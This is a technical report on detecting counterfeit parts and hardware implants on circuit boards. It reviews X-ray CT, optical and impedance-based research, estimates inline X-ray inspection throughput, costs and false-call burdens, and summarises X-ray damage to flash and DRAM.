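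ERAI's figures only partly support this reply. About 60 percent of the parts reported in 2025 were obsolete, but 36 percent were still in production. Some of those had long delivery times, so their buyers may have had idle production lines. Stricter purchasing could still presumably have kept out many of these parts without laboratory work.

The Defense Logistics Agency combines traceability with testing. By 2016 it had separate lists of 39 distributors who could trace their chips to the manufacturer and 20 suppliers with approved testing for untraceable chips. It tested what it bought from anyone else. It also put a plant-based marking on about 85,000 high-risk chips a year, after inspecting them and checking their papers, so that anyone with a hand scanner could look up the supplier and lot.

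Defense officials and contractors told GAO that they were finding fewer counterfeits, partly because they had become stricter about which distributors they used. GIDEP reports fell after 2012, but the agency that bought most of the spare parts was submitting hardly any, so the decline is weak evidence that careful buying or testing had worked.

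## Laboratory tests of automated board comparison

Trained people did most of the comparing in the Moscow search, the River Loop teardown and the counterfeit laboratories. Since about 2015, researchers have been trying to automate that work. Some of their programs score very well, but nearly all the tests used only a few boards, with changes the researchers had made themselves.

### Recovering the wiring from X-rays

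Much of this research comes from the University of Florida. *Non-destructive PCB Reverse Engineering Using X-ray Micro Computed Tomography* (Asadizanjani, Shahbazmohamadi and colleagues, 2015) describes using CT to read the copper layout of a four-layer board that the team had designed. The scanner covered only about 5 by 5 cm at a time, so they divided the 10 by 15 cm board into six areas. They used 3,201 X-ray views and voxels of about 49 µm.

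The paper gives the speed as 4.23 scans an hour in one place and the scan time as 4.23 hours in another. The second figure must be correct, because 3,201 views take over an hour even at 1.2 seconds each, the shortest exposure the team used. The 4.23 hours probably refers to a single area, in which case the whole board took about 25 hours.

The team compared the X-ray slices with the design files by eye and reported that all the traces, connections and vias were clear. They did not count the correct and incorrect traces, or alter a board to see whether the scan would reveal the change.

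The team then scanned a six-layer commercial board with its parts in place. Resistors and plastic switches caused no trouble, but solder and metal connectors produced so many artifacts that the researchers removed the parts with a hot-air gun and scanned the board again. This is practical for a sample board, but not for one that has to go back into service. The brightness of the copper also varied across the image, partly because the room temperature changed from day to night, so the software needed a different brightness cutoff in each area to separate copper from plastic.

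Later programs automated more of the work. For one program to find vias, the operator had to enter their rough size, but a neural network published in 2023 could find them without it. About ten years after the first scans, Sobolewski, Koblah and Forte turned labeled X-ray images into a file that design software can open. Their paper, *A Framework for PCB Design File Reconstruction from X-ray CT Annotations*, still describes removing the parts as a normal step before imaging.

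Researchers developed the program on one layer of a board made in their laboratory, then tested it on that layer and two others from the same board. People had done much of the labeling by hand. The score was the area shared by the original and rebuilt layouts, divided by the total area the two cover together. A perfect copy scores 1, and the program averaged 0.481. If both layouts contain the same amount of copper, about 65 percent of each overlaps the other.

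On one layer, the program mistook the edge of a large copper area for the edge of the board and drew some vias outside the board. It also turned eight-sided vias into circles and rounded the angles of traces to the nearest 45 degrees, because most designers draw traces at multiples of 45 degrees. Someone replacing an obsolete board might welcome this tidying, but it could remove the irregularity that would show an inspector that a trace had been altered.

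At this level of accuracy, a check against the design file would raise false alarms all over a genuine board. An inspector with a golden board can skip the reconstruction and compare the two scans directly, so the low score is weak evidence about how well direct comparison works.

Progress has been slow partly because labeled scans are scarce. *Efficient Pretraining Model based on Multi-Scale Local Visual Field Feature Reconstruction* (2024) explains that collections are small because someone has to label each image pixel by pixel, and that most earlier programs recognized only one kind of feature. Newer programs learn first from unlabeled scans, then from a small labeled set that shows wires, vias and pads.

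### The 98.5 percent result

The most impressive figure for photographs is the 98.5 percent accuracy that Kulkarni and Xu reported in 2021 in *A Deep Learning Approach in Optical Inspection to Detect Hardware Trojans*. (Hardware Trojan is the usual academic term for an implant.) Kulkarni and Xu used a graphics program to draw implants on some of the board scans in an existing collection. The drawings were mostly rectangles, modeled on the chip in the Bloomberg story.

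Software subtracted a clean reference image from each altered one, which left 1,012 differences. A person labeled each difference as an implant, a manufacturing defect or harmless variation. Kulkarni and Xu then trained a neural network on these examples and tested it on 201 differences, 24 of which were implants. It found 21 of the 24 and raised no false alarms on the other 177.

All three errors were therefore escapes, meaning that the network missed three of the 24 implants. A program that never reported an implant would have scored 88 percent on the same test. With so few implants, the network's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 97 percent. The network made no false calls, but its true false-call rate could still be as high as 1.7 percent. At that rate, a genuine board with 100 harmless differences would produce one or two false calls on average.

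A more serious problem is that the test images closely resembled the training images. Both sets came from the same collection, and the same people drew the implants in the same way. Kulkarni and Xu don't state how many boards the collection contained. They explain that the network recognized implants as rectangles and defects as something like ink blots, so it may have learned to tell rectangles from blots. A part soldered to a real board would also have shadows and reflections that a drawing lacks.

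Later image collections have mostly been for factory use. *UniPCB* (2026), for example, tests AI models that handle both images and text on quality inspection. It does not cover tampering.

### Checking the parts list

An inspector without a golden board may still have the parts list. Software then has to find every part in a photograph, identify it and look it up on the list. Zhao, Gurudu and colleagues (2022), in *PCB Component Detection using Computer Vision for Hardware Assurance*, studied how to find the parts, using 15 images of ten boards, some of them from servers. People outlined the parts by hand, and software calculated about 1,200 measures of color, shape and texture to see which ones best separated parts from background. Color did well, although it does not make a black resistor stand out on a black board. The study involved no tampering, so it has no detection rate or false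 call rate for implants.

To identify a part, software usually has to read its markings. *Framework for Automatic PCB Marking Detection and Recognition for Hardware Assurance* (Dizon-Paradis, Capecci and colleagues, 2023) lists many ways this can go wrong. A 220-ohm resistor is marked 221, but upside down the marking looks like 122, which means 1,200 ohms. Stickers hide some markings, and shiny parts reflect the lettering of their neighbors. The label nearest a part on the board may belong to a different part, and one capacitor in the paper's examples had the kind of label normally used for resistors.

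Dizon-Paradis and colleagues propose a dataset and a procedure but have not measured how well the procedure works. They want accuracy close to 100 percent. Even software that identifies 99.9 percent of parts correctly will make one or two mistakes on a board with 1,500 parts, and each could become a false call.

### Searching the design file

Comparison with a design file assumes that the design contains no malicious circuits. If the customer distrusts the designer, software can search the file for suspicious circuits. The main obstacle is again a lack of examples. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (Hoque, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that automatically adds implants to design files. The researchers used it to make about 150 altered versions of ten open-source boards.

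*PCB-Level Trojan Insertion System* (Bhunia, 2022), a report for the US Air Force, describes a program trained to detect implants in circuit board designs. The researchers made 15 harmless variants of each of ten designs, as well as versions with implants. They trained the program on some designs and tested it on others. On complete designs, its best accuracy was 95.8 percent for implants made of ordinary parts and 86.2 percent for implants built around a custom chip.

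Bhunia concludes that fewer than 5 percent of clean designs set off an alarm, but the published results don't support this. Let a be the number of implanted designs the program caught, b the number of false calls, and c the number of clean designs it passed. In the 86.2 percent result, the program caught every implant, so

accuracy = (a + c) / (a + b + c)

precision = a / (a + b)

Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was also 86.2 percent. Because the program made some false calls, the two figures can be equal only if it flagged essentially every clean design. The 95.8 percent result implies a false call rate of about 13 percent. These calculations assume that the figures in each result come from a single test, not averages of several.

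The test designs also resembled the training designs. Nine of the ten came from one family of open-source boards, and the same tool had inserted all the implants. The method also can't detect anything that a factory or an interceptor adds to the finished board.

It does have one advantage over comparison. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (Srinivasan, Turnbull and Pearce, 2026) mentions a product whose exposed debugging port let attackers take it over. If the port was part of the design, a golden board would have had it too, and a comparison would have found no difference.

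### Measuring the power network

A board's power delivery network is the copper and components that bring power from the voltage regulators to the chips. Its impedance, or opposition to alternating current, changes with frequency. Most added chips need power, and connecting one to the network changes the curve of impedance against frequency. An inspector can therefore look for added chips by comparing impedance curves instead of images.

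Zhu and colleagues measure the curve with the board switched off. They touch probes to a few points on the power network, send signals from 300 kHz to 3 GHz and record the response at 1,024 frequencies. The probes cost about $20 each, not counting the instrument that analyzes the signals. Software calculates the Fréchet distance between the board's curve and the curves of genuine boards. Roughly, this is the largest gap between two curves when their points are matched in sequence to make that gap as small as possible. The alarm threshold is the average distance between genuine boards plus three standard deviations.

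They tested 76 boards in all:

| Board | Number | Change to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom test board | 4 | Added parts that jumpers connect or disconnect | No errors |
| Arduino Due | 10 | Three added circuits on each of 5 boards | No errors |
| PYNQ-Z1 development board | 5 | Recycled main chip on 2 boards | No errors |
| PYNQ-Z2 development board | 5 | Recycled main chip on 2 boards | False calls and escapes with a single threshold |
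| Desktop computer motherboard | 7 | One different transistor on 3 boards | No errors |
| Intel network card | 6 | 3 counterfeit cards | No errors |
| Arduino Uno | 39 | 26 boards from two other makers, treated as clones | No errors |

These results are stronger than those for photographs because the boards were real and some of the changes were small. The team bought the counterfeit network cards rather than making imitations for the test. The software could recognize the counterfeits even while they were plugged into a motherboard, by measuring through a pin on the motherboard. But most of the groups were tiny, and the genuine boards in each test were usually closely related to those used to set the threshold.

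### How much genuine boards differ

The motherboard result can also be read as a warning about false calls, because all seven boards were genuine. The manufacturer had made them on two production lines that used different transistors in one position, and Zhu and colleagues treated the boards from one line as counterfeits for the test. An inspector whose references all came from the other line would have wrongly flagged three boards.

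The PYNQ-Z2 boards had a similar problem. One genuine board had a main chip made 12 weeks earlier than the chips on the other two. That board differed from the other two more than one of them differed from a board with a recycled chip, so no single threshold could sort the boards correctly. Two batches of Arduino Uno clones from one maker looked identical but had different impedance curves.

Images also vary for other reasons. A substitute capacitor may have a different color, and a revised board may have parts in new places, as with F-Secure's Cisco switches. A warped board shifts some parts relative to the camera. Rework, the repair or replacement of parts after assembly, can leave flux or uneven solder that is visible in the image. Rework affects the impedance curve much less. When Zhu and colleagues removed the main chips from the five PYNQ-Z1 boards and soldered them back on, the curves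 moved by distances of 2.7 to 11.4, far below the suggested alarm threshold of 100.

The threshold depends on how much genuine boards vary. Suppose software gives each board a difference score, and genuine boards from one production line average 10, with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold three standard deviations above the average would be 16. An implant that adds 12 points brings a typical board to 22, well above the threshold.

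The manufacturer then opens a second line that uses a substitute part, and its genuine boards average 20 with the same spread. About 98 percent of them will exceed 16 and be false calls. If the inspector pools equal numbers of boards from both lines, the average is 15, the standard deviation is 5.4 and the threshold rises to 31. The false calls nearly disappear, but a first-line board that contains an implant and measures 22 now passes.

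Keeping a separate reference for each line solves this problem because the threshold can stay at 16 for both. Zhu and colleagues tried something similar on the Arduino Uno boards, comparing each one with labeled boards from four groups. With four reference boards per group and three measuring points, the software sorted the boards without errors. However, the inspector would need trusted boards from every batch, and the first boards of a new batch would still look suspicious.

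### A simulated reference

Saadat Safa and colleagues tried to replace the golden board with a simulation. They used electromagnetic simulation software to predict from the design files how the board should reflect electrical signals between 1 MHz and 1 GHz, then compared the prediction with measurements.

The researchers tested one board of their own design. With no components mounted, the measured curve had nearly the same shape as the simulated one but was 17.2 MHz off, a shift they attribute to impurities in the board material. They then imitated tampering by adding capacitors in steps. After stretching the curves to line them up, they scored how far each measurement was from each simulation, with a low score meaning a close match.

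Most mismatches were obvious, with scores above 700, but a few were not. When the design called for three capacitors, the correct board scored 30, and a board missing one of them scored 33. That capacitor was on a neighboring power network, which the probe measured only indirectly. The board with seven capacitors matched the simulation with five (a score of 60) more closely than its own simulation (170).

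The highest score for a correct board was 212, so a single threshold for all designs, if loose enough to accept every correct board, would also have accepted several wrong ones. Separate thresholds for each design would have worked on these measurements. However, the difference between 30 and 33 is small enough that ordinary variation could erase it, and one board is not enough to estimate that variation.

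The researchers tested counterfeit parts only by changing values in the simulation. The method also requires good estimates of each component's parasitic properties, the small unintended resistance and inductance found in all real components. Saadat Safa and colleagues note that even the vendors may not know these precisely. Simulation removes the need for a trusted golden board, which has the correct values built in, but requires a great deal of accurate data about the board's parts.

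Newer work also uses electrical measurement. *ChipletQuake* (2025) moves the impedance sensor onto the chip to check the dies and connecting layers inside a package. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) covers checking devices by their power use. It describes comparing measurements with the expected spread across a population to flag suspect parts, and warns that interpreting images without a trusted baseline is subjective and error-prone.

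### What images and impedance each miss

Impedance measurements can reveal a chip with the right package and markings but different silicon, a worn or substituted component that looks normal, or a counterfeit card hidden from the camera. But the result is only a distance between curves, and Zhu and colleagues say their method isn't designed to identify the cause. Someone still has to find the difference on the board and explain it, which is much easier with a picture.

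Another weakness is that the team measured only one of the motherboard's more than 30 separate supply voltages. In their simulations, doubling the number of capacitors also made detection less accurate, which is a concern for server boards because they have so many.

Images can reveal objects that have no connection to the power network, such as a tracker with its own battery. They also show where an added part is and which traces lead to it. Mehta and colleagues estimate that a camera takes seconds per image, while an X-ray takes hours. Inspectors could therefore save a lot of time by photographing every board and measuring its impedance, then X-raying only the boards that either method flags. However, a board whose implant escaped both checks would not be X-rayed.

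Both kinds of inspection may miss slight changes to traces. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that altering a trace's cross-section can make it wear out sooner, while the change in resistance may be too small for an inspection to detect. An X-ray scan of a whole board could easily be too coarse to show the altered cross-section.

### Planted changes and real opponents

A test score is an average over the changes that researchers chose to plant, but an attacker who knows the method can choose the change it handles worst. Suppose software always detects 19 of 20 kinds of implant and always misses the other. It would score 95 percent in a test with equal numbers of each kind, but it would detect nothing if an attacker found the weakness and used only the kind it misses.

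Planted changes may also be too easy to detect. Hoque and colleagues point out that researchers who make their own implants have no guarantee that these would get past existing inspections, as a real implant would have to. A detector can then do well in tests because of some peculiarity in the examples and still fail in use. Generating many examples automatically only partly helps, because the tool works from templates its developers devised.

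Hoque and colleagues expect that an opponent who knows the customer has a golden design will prefer to alter the board's inner layers, where a camera can't see. An optical test with implants drawn on the surface, like that of Kulkarni and Xu, therefore measures how well inspection detects the kind of tampering such an opponent has most reason to avoid.

Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing against such an opponent, by simulating an added chip placed where it would be hard to detect. The software was right at most 52.3 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, when it used measurements from single points elsewhere on the network. It did much better with measurements between points on either side of the chip.

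The team argues that an attacker who evades one detection method usually becomes easier to catch with another. For example, an implant with its own battery avoids the power network, but most commercial batteries are more than 6 mm across, so it has a good chance of being spotted on camera. This is a good reason to combine methods, though the team did not test any combination against people trying to evade it.

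A convincing trial would use real boards from several production batches. One team, knowing how the inspection works, would alter some of the boards, and another would inspect them all without knowing which were genuine. None of these experiments did this. Srinivasan and colleagues examined 227 papers for their 2026 survey and concluded that security automation for circuit boards remains under-researched. They write that no automated tool yet has the context and knowledge of a security professional.

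## X-ray inspection on server board production lines

Factory X-ray machines make three-dimensional images of assembled boards in less than a minute each, whereas the University of Florida team needed about a day for one board. At vendors' advertised speeds, an accelerator board would take about two minutes. Factories use these machines to find bad solder joints, and finding implants would require different software and probably more people to check alarms.

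### How the machines keep up with the line

An inline X-ray machine that is slower than the rest of the production line holds up every board behind it. Shichiro's *High-speed Inspection Technology by Continuous Movement between Fields of View* reports that customers commonly want a board about 200 mm square inspected in 30 seconds or less. Omron's VT-X700, released in 2009, was often too slow. On one car-electronics line it took about 70 seconds per board, but the line allowed only 37. Many factories therefore kept the machine off the line and X-rayed only samples.

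In its successor, the VT-X750, a conveyor brings in each board and a small camera measures how far the board is from its intended position. The machine then images one field of view after another. For each field, the X-ray source and the detector move in circles while the board stays still, and a graphics processor turns the resulting pictures into a three-dimensional image. Software extracts the slices at the height of the solder joints, measures the solder, and passes or fails each joint.

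Omron gained most of the VT-X750's speed by changing how the parts move. The earlier VT-X700 stopped for every picture, which kept the pictures sharp but shook the machine so hard that the X-ray source had to stay fixed. The board and detector had to turn instead, and the detector had a long way to travel. The VT-X750 takes its pictures without stopping. This causes some blur, so the machine records when it takes each picture, and the reconstruction software allows for where the source and detector were at that moment. Shichiro reports that the time per field fell from 7.7 to 3.2 seconds, and the time for a car-electronics board from about 70 to 35 seconds. These savings imply that the machine imaged about eight fields on that board.

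The first versions of the VT-X750 still braked after each field and accelerated again at the next. The third version accelerates while moving between fields and starts the next circle at the point it can reach fastest. In a trial on eight fields of a customer's board, this cut the circling time by about 30 percent and the travel time by about 40 percent. Those savings would make the machine 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, which fits the factor of 1.5 that Shichiro gives, though all these measurements are Omron's own.

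### How long an accelerator board would take

Omron's *High-speed automated X-ray CT inspection system VT-X750*, a sales brochure, advertises an inspection time of about 20 seconds for a 160 × 240 mm board, excluding loading and unloading. The board carries two ball-grid packages with 2,000 to 3,000 connections each, a few other large parts, and about 1,500 small ones. ViTrox, a rival manufacturer, advertises 1.85 seconds per field of view.

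An accelerator board of 400 × 500 mm has about 5.2 times the area of Omron's example. If scanning time grows in proportion to area, then

scanning time = 20 s × (400 × 500) / (160 × 240) ≈ 104 s

If we assume that moving each board in and out takes another 20 seconds, each board occupies the machine for 124 seconds. A machine running nonstop could inspect about 700 boards a day.

Omron's 20-second figure may not cover the entire board. If the third version needs about 2.2 seconds per field, it can image nine fields in 20 seconds. Nine fields could cover the board only if each were about 65 mm wide. With a detector 2,000 pixels across, the voxels would then measure about 33 µm, coarser than any setting the machine offers. Either the detector has more pixels than that, or the machine skipped areas that had no joints to inspect.

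ViTrox's figure gives a second estimate, this time for the whole board. The table assumes a detector 2,000 pixels wide, no overlap between fields, and 1.85 seconds per field at every voxel size.

| Voxel size | Width of field | Fields for a 400 × 500 mm board | Scanning time | Boards per day with 20 s of handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 µm | 60 mm | 63 | 2 minutes | 630 |
| 15 µm | 30 mm | 238 | 7 minutes | 190 |
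| 10 µm | 20 mm | 500 | 15 minutes | 90 |
| 6 µm | 12 mm | 1,428 | 44 minutes | 32 |

At the coarsest setting, the result is close to the estimate from Omron's figure. A 30 µm voxel is fine enough to show an added part as small as the chip in the Bloomberg story. It is much less suitable for checking inner wiring, because copper layers 0.1 mm apart would be separated by only about three voxels, and laminography smears features from one layer into the next.

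ViTrox also sells a two-lane machine that loads one board while scanning another, and advertises up to 45 to 50 percent more throughput. If the gain comes from overlapping loading with scanning, an accelerator board would benefit much less, because removing all 20 seconds of handling from a 124-second cycle would raise throughput by only 19 percent.

### Why two minutes is optimistic

The brochure times are for boards that are easier to X-ray than an accelerator board, partly because they contain less copper. If each layer were solid copper 35 µm thick, six layers would let through about 74 percent of a 60 keV beam and 20 layers about 37 percent. The machine would need twice the exposure to collect as many X-rays through the 20-layer board, which would also double the dose.

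Heat sinks can be a much bigger obstacle. A 5 mm aluminum plate lets through about 69 percent of the same beam, but 5 mm of copper lets through less than 0.1 percent. Omron's *High-speed CT X-ray automated inspection system VT-X850* describes a machine with a more powerful X-ray tube for parts with thick heat sinks or shielding, and lists generative AI and data center boards among its applications. The greater penetration comes with less detail. The VT-X850's voxels are 15 µm at best, and 25 µm in one version, whereas the VT-X750's can be as small as 3 µm.

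A factory can avoid this problem by X-raying boards before workers attach the heat sinks. In a data center, technicians would have to remove and refit each heat sink, which would probably take longer than the scan. The standard VT-X750 also accepts only boards lighter than 4 kg, or 8 kg with an option, though the VT-X850 takes up to 40 kg. The machines weigh 3.1 and 5.5 tonnes, so technicians would usually have to bring the boards to them.

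Area also predicts the number of joints poorly. A large processor package can have thousands of connections in a few square centimeters, and small joints need small voxels. According to the table, reducing the voxel size from 30 to 15 µm nearly quadruples the scanning time. An operator can limit fine voxels to the areas under the densest packages, which is sensible for checking solder but leaves the rest of the board at lower resolution.

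The vendors' sensitivity figures depend on favorable conditions too. ViTrox's specification *V810Ai S2 XLW*, for a machine that inspects boards up to 1.3 m square, gives 0.045 mm as the narrowest accidental solder bridge the machine can detect. According to a footnote, this figure applies only to features in a single plane, with nothing but an ordinary multilayer board absorbing X-rays in or near the beam's path. Many joints on a crowded server board will have another part above or below them.

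Board size is not a serious obstacle to X-ray inspection. Viscom's *iX7059 PCB Inspection (XL)* advertises an inline machine for server motherboards that handles boards up to 1.4 m long.

### What the machine costs

Manufacturers of inline machines rarely publish prices, but public contracts indicate roughly what X-ray equipment costs. Newcastle University's *(NU/1609-6) Supply of an X-ray Inspection System for Electronics Manufacture* (2021) records a contract worth £251,088 before tax, including delivery, commissioning and at least a year's warranty. TED (2023), the European Union's tender journal, records €263,740 for a 3D X-ray inspection system at a microelectronics research center in Tours. The Publications Office of the EU lists a contract worth €178,683 for a system to test electronic assemblies automatically.

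None of the notices identifies the equipment as an inline machine. An inline machine, which moves boards along a production line and inspects them unattended, probably costs more, so this estimate assumes a price of $600,000, or $120,000 a year over five years. Maintenance, at an assumed 10 percent of the purchase price, adds $60,000 a year. Even running all year at its full rated power of 2.4 kVA, the VT-X750 would use about $3,000 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

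The total is about $183,000 a year. At the speed estimated from Omron's figure, a machine that runs 80 percent of the time inspects about 200,000 accelerator boards a year, so each board costs roughly 90 cents to inspect. Scanning the whole board with 10 µm voxels raises the cost to about $7 per board. These figures exclude staff costs.

Programming adds a fixed cost for each board model. ViTrox says that converting the design data and developing the program takes 4 hours to 1.5 days. Twelve hours of an engineer's time at $60 an hour would cost $720. This is negligible for a factory that makes 100,000 identical boards, but an inspector with only 100 boards of one model would pay about $7 per board.

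Prices may also be rising. In April 2026, stock analysts quoted in The Star's *AI surge fuels ViTrox Corp's growth trajectory* (2026) argued that limited production capacity allowed ViTrox to charge more, as makers of AI servers became more important customers. By August, a shortage of X-ray tubes was limiting the company's production, according to BusinessToday's *Upbeat On ViTrox After Record 3QFY26 Revenue Guidance* (2026). A government that suddenly wanted dozens of machines would compete for them with the factories that build AI servers.

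### False calls cost more than the scan

ViTrox specifies a false call rate of 500 to 1,000 parts per million. The specification does not define "parts", but electronics factories usually count individual solder joints. If ViTrox does the same, a board with 10,000 joints would produce an average of 5 to 10 false calls.

Omron's example board has 4,000 to 6,000 joints under its two ball-grid packages. Its 1,500 small parts have two joints each, which adds about 3,000, and its other packages bring the total to perhaps 10,000. An accelerator board with 5.2 times the area and the same density would have roughly 50,000 joints, and would produce 25 to 50 false calls even if it had no defects.

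If a reviewer needs 20 seconds per alarm and costs $40 an hour, including overheads, reviewing one board takes 8 to 17 minutes and costs $6 to $11. That is at least six times the machine's cost per board. At 700 boards a day, each X-ray machine would need 12 to 24 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A factory could not operate this way for long and would presumably loosen the program's limits or automate the review.

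ViTrox offers AI software that sorts real defects from false ones with "up to 95% accuracy". If the software correctly dismissed 95 percent of the false calls, people would review only one to three per board, and the total cost would fall to between $1 and $2. But "up to" describes the best case, and a single accuracy figure does not separate false calls that the software keeps from real defects that it dismisses. If it is also right about 95 percent of the real defects, it dismisses one in 20 of them. Pfab and Rothering's filters for optical alarms did no better than that once the boards had changed.

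The specification contains no escape rate, and a customer cannot judge the machine from its false call rate alone. A factory cannot learn its escape rate from normal operation, because nobody knows about the faults the machine missed. To measure it, someone has to run boards with known faults through the machine, or cut up a sample of passed boards to examine the joints.

### Why an extra part can pass

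An inline X-ray machine's program takes the position and type of each component from the design data and assigns each joint a set of measurements. For a solder ball, the software might measure the diameter and the share of the area taken up by voids (gas bubbles in the solder). Nordson's *X-series SMT setup* describes a library of algorithms specifically for components and solder joints.

The software does not measure an implant soldered to an empty part of the board, because the implant is not on the list. The board will pass even if the implant is plainly visible in the X-ray image. If the area has no joints, the machine may not image it. A board with a chip between its layers will also pass, because the software extracts slices only at the height of the joints.

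An implant that replaces a listed part may still raise an alarm, because its joints may have the wrong shape or position. Omron also lists "foreign object" among the things the VT-X750 can inspect for, but this check is probably meant for debris, since the VT-X850 brochure mentions foreign matter together with solder scraps. The check could find a stray solder ball between two joints, where the software is already measuring, but it may miss a neatly soldered part in an empty area, which is neither close to a listed joint nor shaped like debris.

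To detect tampering, the machine would have to image every field, including those without joints, and compare the entire image with a golden reference. The table suggests that full coverage at 30 µm takes about two minutes, so scanning time need not rise much. The scans would produce more data, but a manageable amount. A slab 400 × 500 mm and 3 mm thick contains 22 billion 30 µm voxels, or 44 gigabytes at two bytes each. Scanning 700 boards a day would produce about 31 terabytes daily, most of which the operator could delete after the comparison.

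Nordson's *AXI X Series* already includes a patented mode that compares a board with a golden sample and removes the background. GÖPEL electronic's *Automatic X-Ray Inspection with X Line · 3D* describes a machine that combines X-ray and optical inspection, so it could compare both kinds of image in one pass. Neither feature is evidence that the machine would catch an implant. A fair test would have to include boards with added parts in places where the inspection program lists none.

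Reviewing the alarms would also be harder. A trained operator can often tell from one picture whether a joint is sound, but deciding whether an unfamiliar part belongs on the board may require the manufacturer's records. Suppose one genuine board in ten had a single unexplained difference that took half an hour to resolve. For a machine inspecting 700 boards a day, this would add up to 35 hours of work each day. Five people could manage that, but ten differences per board would require 500 people. Whether tamper inspection is feasible on the line therefore depends mainly on how alike genuine boards are, which the makers of solder-joint inspection machines have had little reason to measure.

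### Siemens, Nvidia and the virtual golden board

In October 2026, Siemens and Nvidia announced a way to prepare optical inspection before a factory has built the first board of a new product. Engineers normally need a physical prototype to set up and train the inspection (Evertiq, *Siemens partners with Nvidia to advance AI-powered PCB inspection*, 2026). Siemens says this used to take several weeks at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany.

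In the new process, Siemens software first checks the board's design, parts list and component data and assembles them into a digital model of the finished board. Nvidia's Cosmos, a family of AI models that generate images and video, then turns the digital model into photorealistic pictures. Some show a perfect board, which Siemens calls a "virtual" golden board, and others show defects. Engineers use the pictures to train and calibrate the cameras' software. Once production begins, another AI program examines each alarm and helps decide whether it indicates a real defect.

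Design & Reuse's *Siemens and NVIDIA advance AI-powered PCB inspection from Digital Twin to factory*, which reproduces the announcement, lists three project targets, not test results: up to 85 percent less manual engineering work, more than 40 percent fewer false calls, and an improvement of more than 5 percent in the share of boards that pass the first time. The false-call target means little without a limit on how many real defects the second program may dismiss, like the one Pfab and Rothering set.

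GÖPEL electronic's *Programme optimization by using a Digital Twin of a PCB* describes earlier work with Siemens on creating optical inspection programs without an assembled board. The main addition in 2026 is realistic images, which let engineers train the software on defects that have not yet occurred. Erlangen makes boards for motor drives and frequency converters, so the project has yet to show that the method works on a dense server board.

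A virtual golden board would have advantages over a physical one for tamper inspection. Because it comes from the design data, it could expose an implant that a factory had added to every board. An inspector could also prepare for a new accelerator model without first obtaining a board and proving it genuine. However, the design data would have to be trustworthy and up to date.

An image generator can also introduce errors. If it draws a capacitor in the wrong color or leaves out a sticker, every genuine board will differ from the reference. Engineers can correct these errors by comparing the reference with real boards, but the reference then depends partly on the factory that made them.

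A further limitation is that the training pictures show production faults, such as a missing or crooked part, so software trained on them may be no better at recognizing an implant. Engineers could also generate pictures of boards with added chips, but the software might learn the style of the pictures rather than the chips, as Kulkarni and Xu's network may have done. The Siemens system also prepares only cameras, not X-ray machines. A simulated reference for X-ray inspection would have to allow for differences in solder shape between genuine boards.

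## What X-ray dose does to flash memory and DRAM

An inspector looking for implants has to X-ray the whole board, including memory chips that tolerate radiation poorly, while a factory checking solder can skip much of it. The inspector may also want to repeat the scan every few months. Flash memory holds a server's firmware and keeps its data without power. DRAM is the fast working memory and loses its contents when the power goes off.

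### How the damage happens

A flash cell is a transistor containing a small conductor, the floating gate, surrounded by insulating oxide. Electrons stored on the gate raise the voltage at which the transistor switches on, and the chip reads the cell by testing that threshold. Kumari, Davies and colleagues (2018) explain in *State-of-the-Art Flash Chips for Dosimetry Applications* how radiation lowers the threshold. X-rays knock electrons loose in the oxide and leave behind positive charges called holes. Some holes reach the gate and cancel stored electrons. Others stay trapped in the oxide, where they offset the electrons that remain. X-rays can also give stored electrons enough energy to escape. If the threshold falls too far, the chip reads a stored 0 as a 1.

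A flash cell that stores one bit uses two charge levels. Storing two bits takes four levels and storing three takes eight, so the levels are closer together and a much smaller loss of charge causes an error.

Radiation also affects the circuits around the cells. Many flash chips have a charge pump, which boosts the supply voltage high enough to erase data. As trapped charge shifts the threshold voltages of the pump's transistors, the pump's output voltage falls, and erasing slows down or fails.

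A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every cell many times a second. Radiation creates defects and trapped charge that increase the leakage, so some cells hold data for less time. Ditali, Ma and Johnston (2007), in *X-Ray Radiation Effect in DRAM Retention Time*, a study from the memory maker Micron, call this latent damage, meaning that the dose in most inspections is too low to make a chip fail but may still weaken it.

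### Exposure tests on flash

*Effects of x-ray exposure on NOR and NAND flash memories* (Sharma, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2016) reports tests funded by the US agency that investigates plane crashes, which often X-rays damaged memory chips before trying to recover their data. NOR flash often holds firmware, while the denser NAND type is used in solid-state drives. The first errors appeared at 75 to 150 Gy in the NAND chip, which had 48 nm features and one bit per cell, and at 250 to 450 Gy in the older NOR chip, which had 250 nm features and two bits per cell. A half-hour flat X-ray inspection delivered about 15 Gy, and a CT scan delivered 150 to 200 Gy.

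The abstract reports that normal CT scans corrupted neither type of chip. However, the paper describes a CT scan of only the NOR chip, and by its own figures, the CT dose was at or above the level at which the NAND chip began to fail.

In *Analyzing the Impact of X-ray Tomography on the Reliability of Integrated Circuits*, Dogan, Alam and colleagues (2015) looked for lasting damage as well as wrong bits. They X-rayed 12 NOR flash chips for hours at 60 to 120 kV, through a 1 mm aluminum filter. No stored bit changed, but the older chips, with 400 nm features, became slower to erase. After 3¾ hours at 60 kV, one took 9.5 seconds to erase instead of 3.2. After 3¾ hours at 120 kV, another could no longer erase part of its memory until the team supplied the higher voltage for erasing from outside the chip. After two more hours of exposure, it failed even with the outside supply. Chips with 150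 nm features barely changed in 7¾ hours. The team did not measure the dose, so these times cannot be converted into a limit for other machines.

Dogan and colleagues expect newer chips to resist X-rays better because their thinner oxides trap less charge. This is reasonable for lasting damage, but X-rays corrupt stored data more easily in newer chips. *Impact of X-Ray Exposure on a Triple-Level-Cell NAND Flash* (Gadlage, Kay and colleagues, 2013) reports errors in three-bit cells at only 0.5 Gy, a dose the X-ray machine delivered in a few seconds. In the 20 nm chip with two-bit cells that Kumari and colleagues tested, the number of wrong bits began to rise at 1 Gy.

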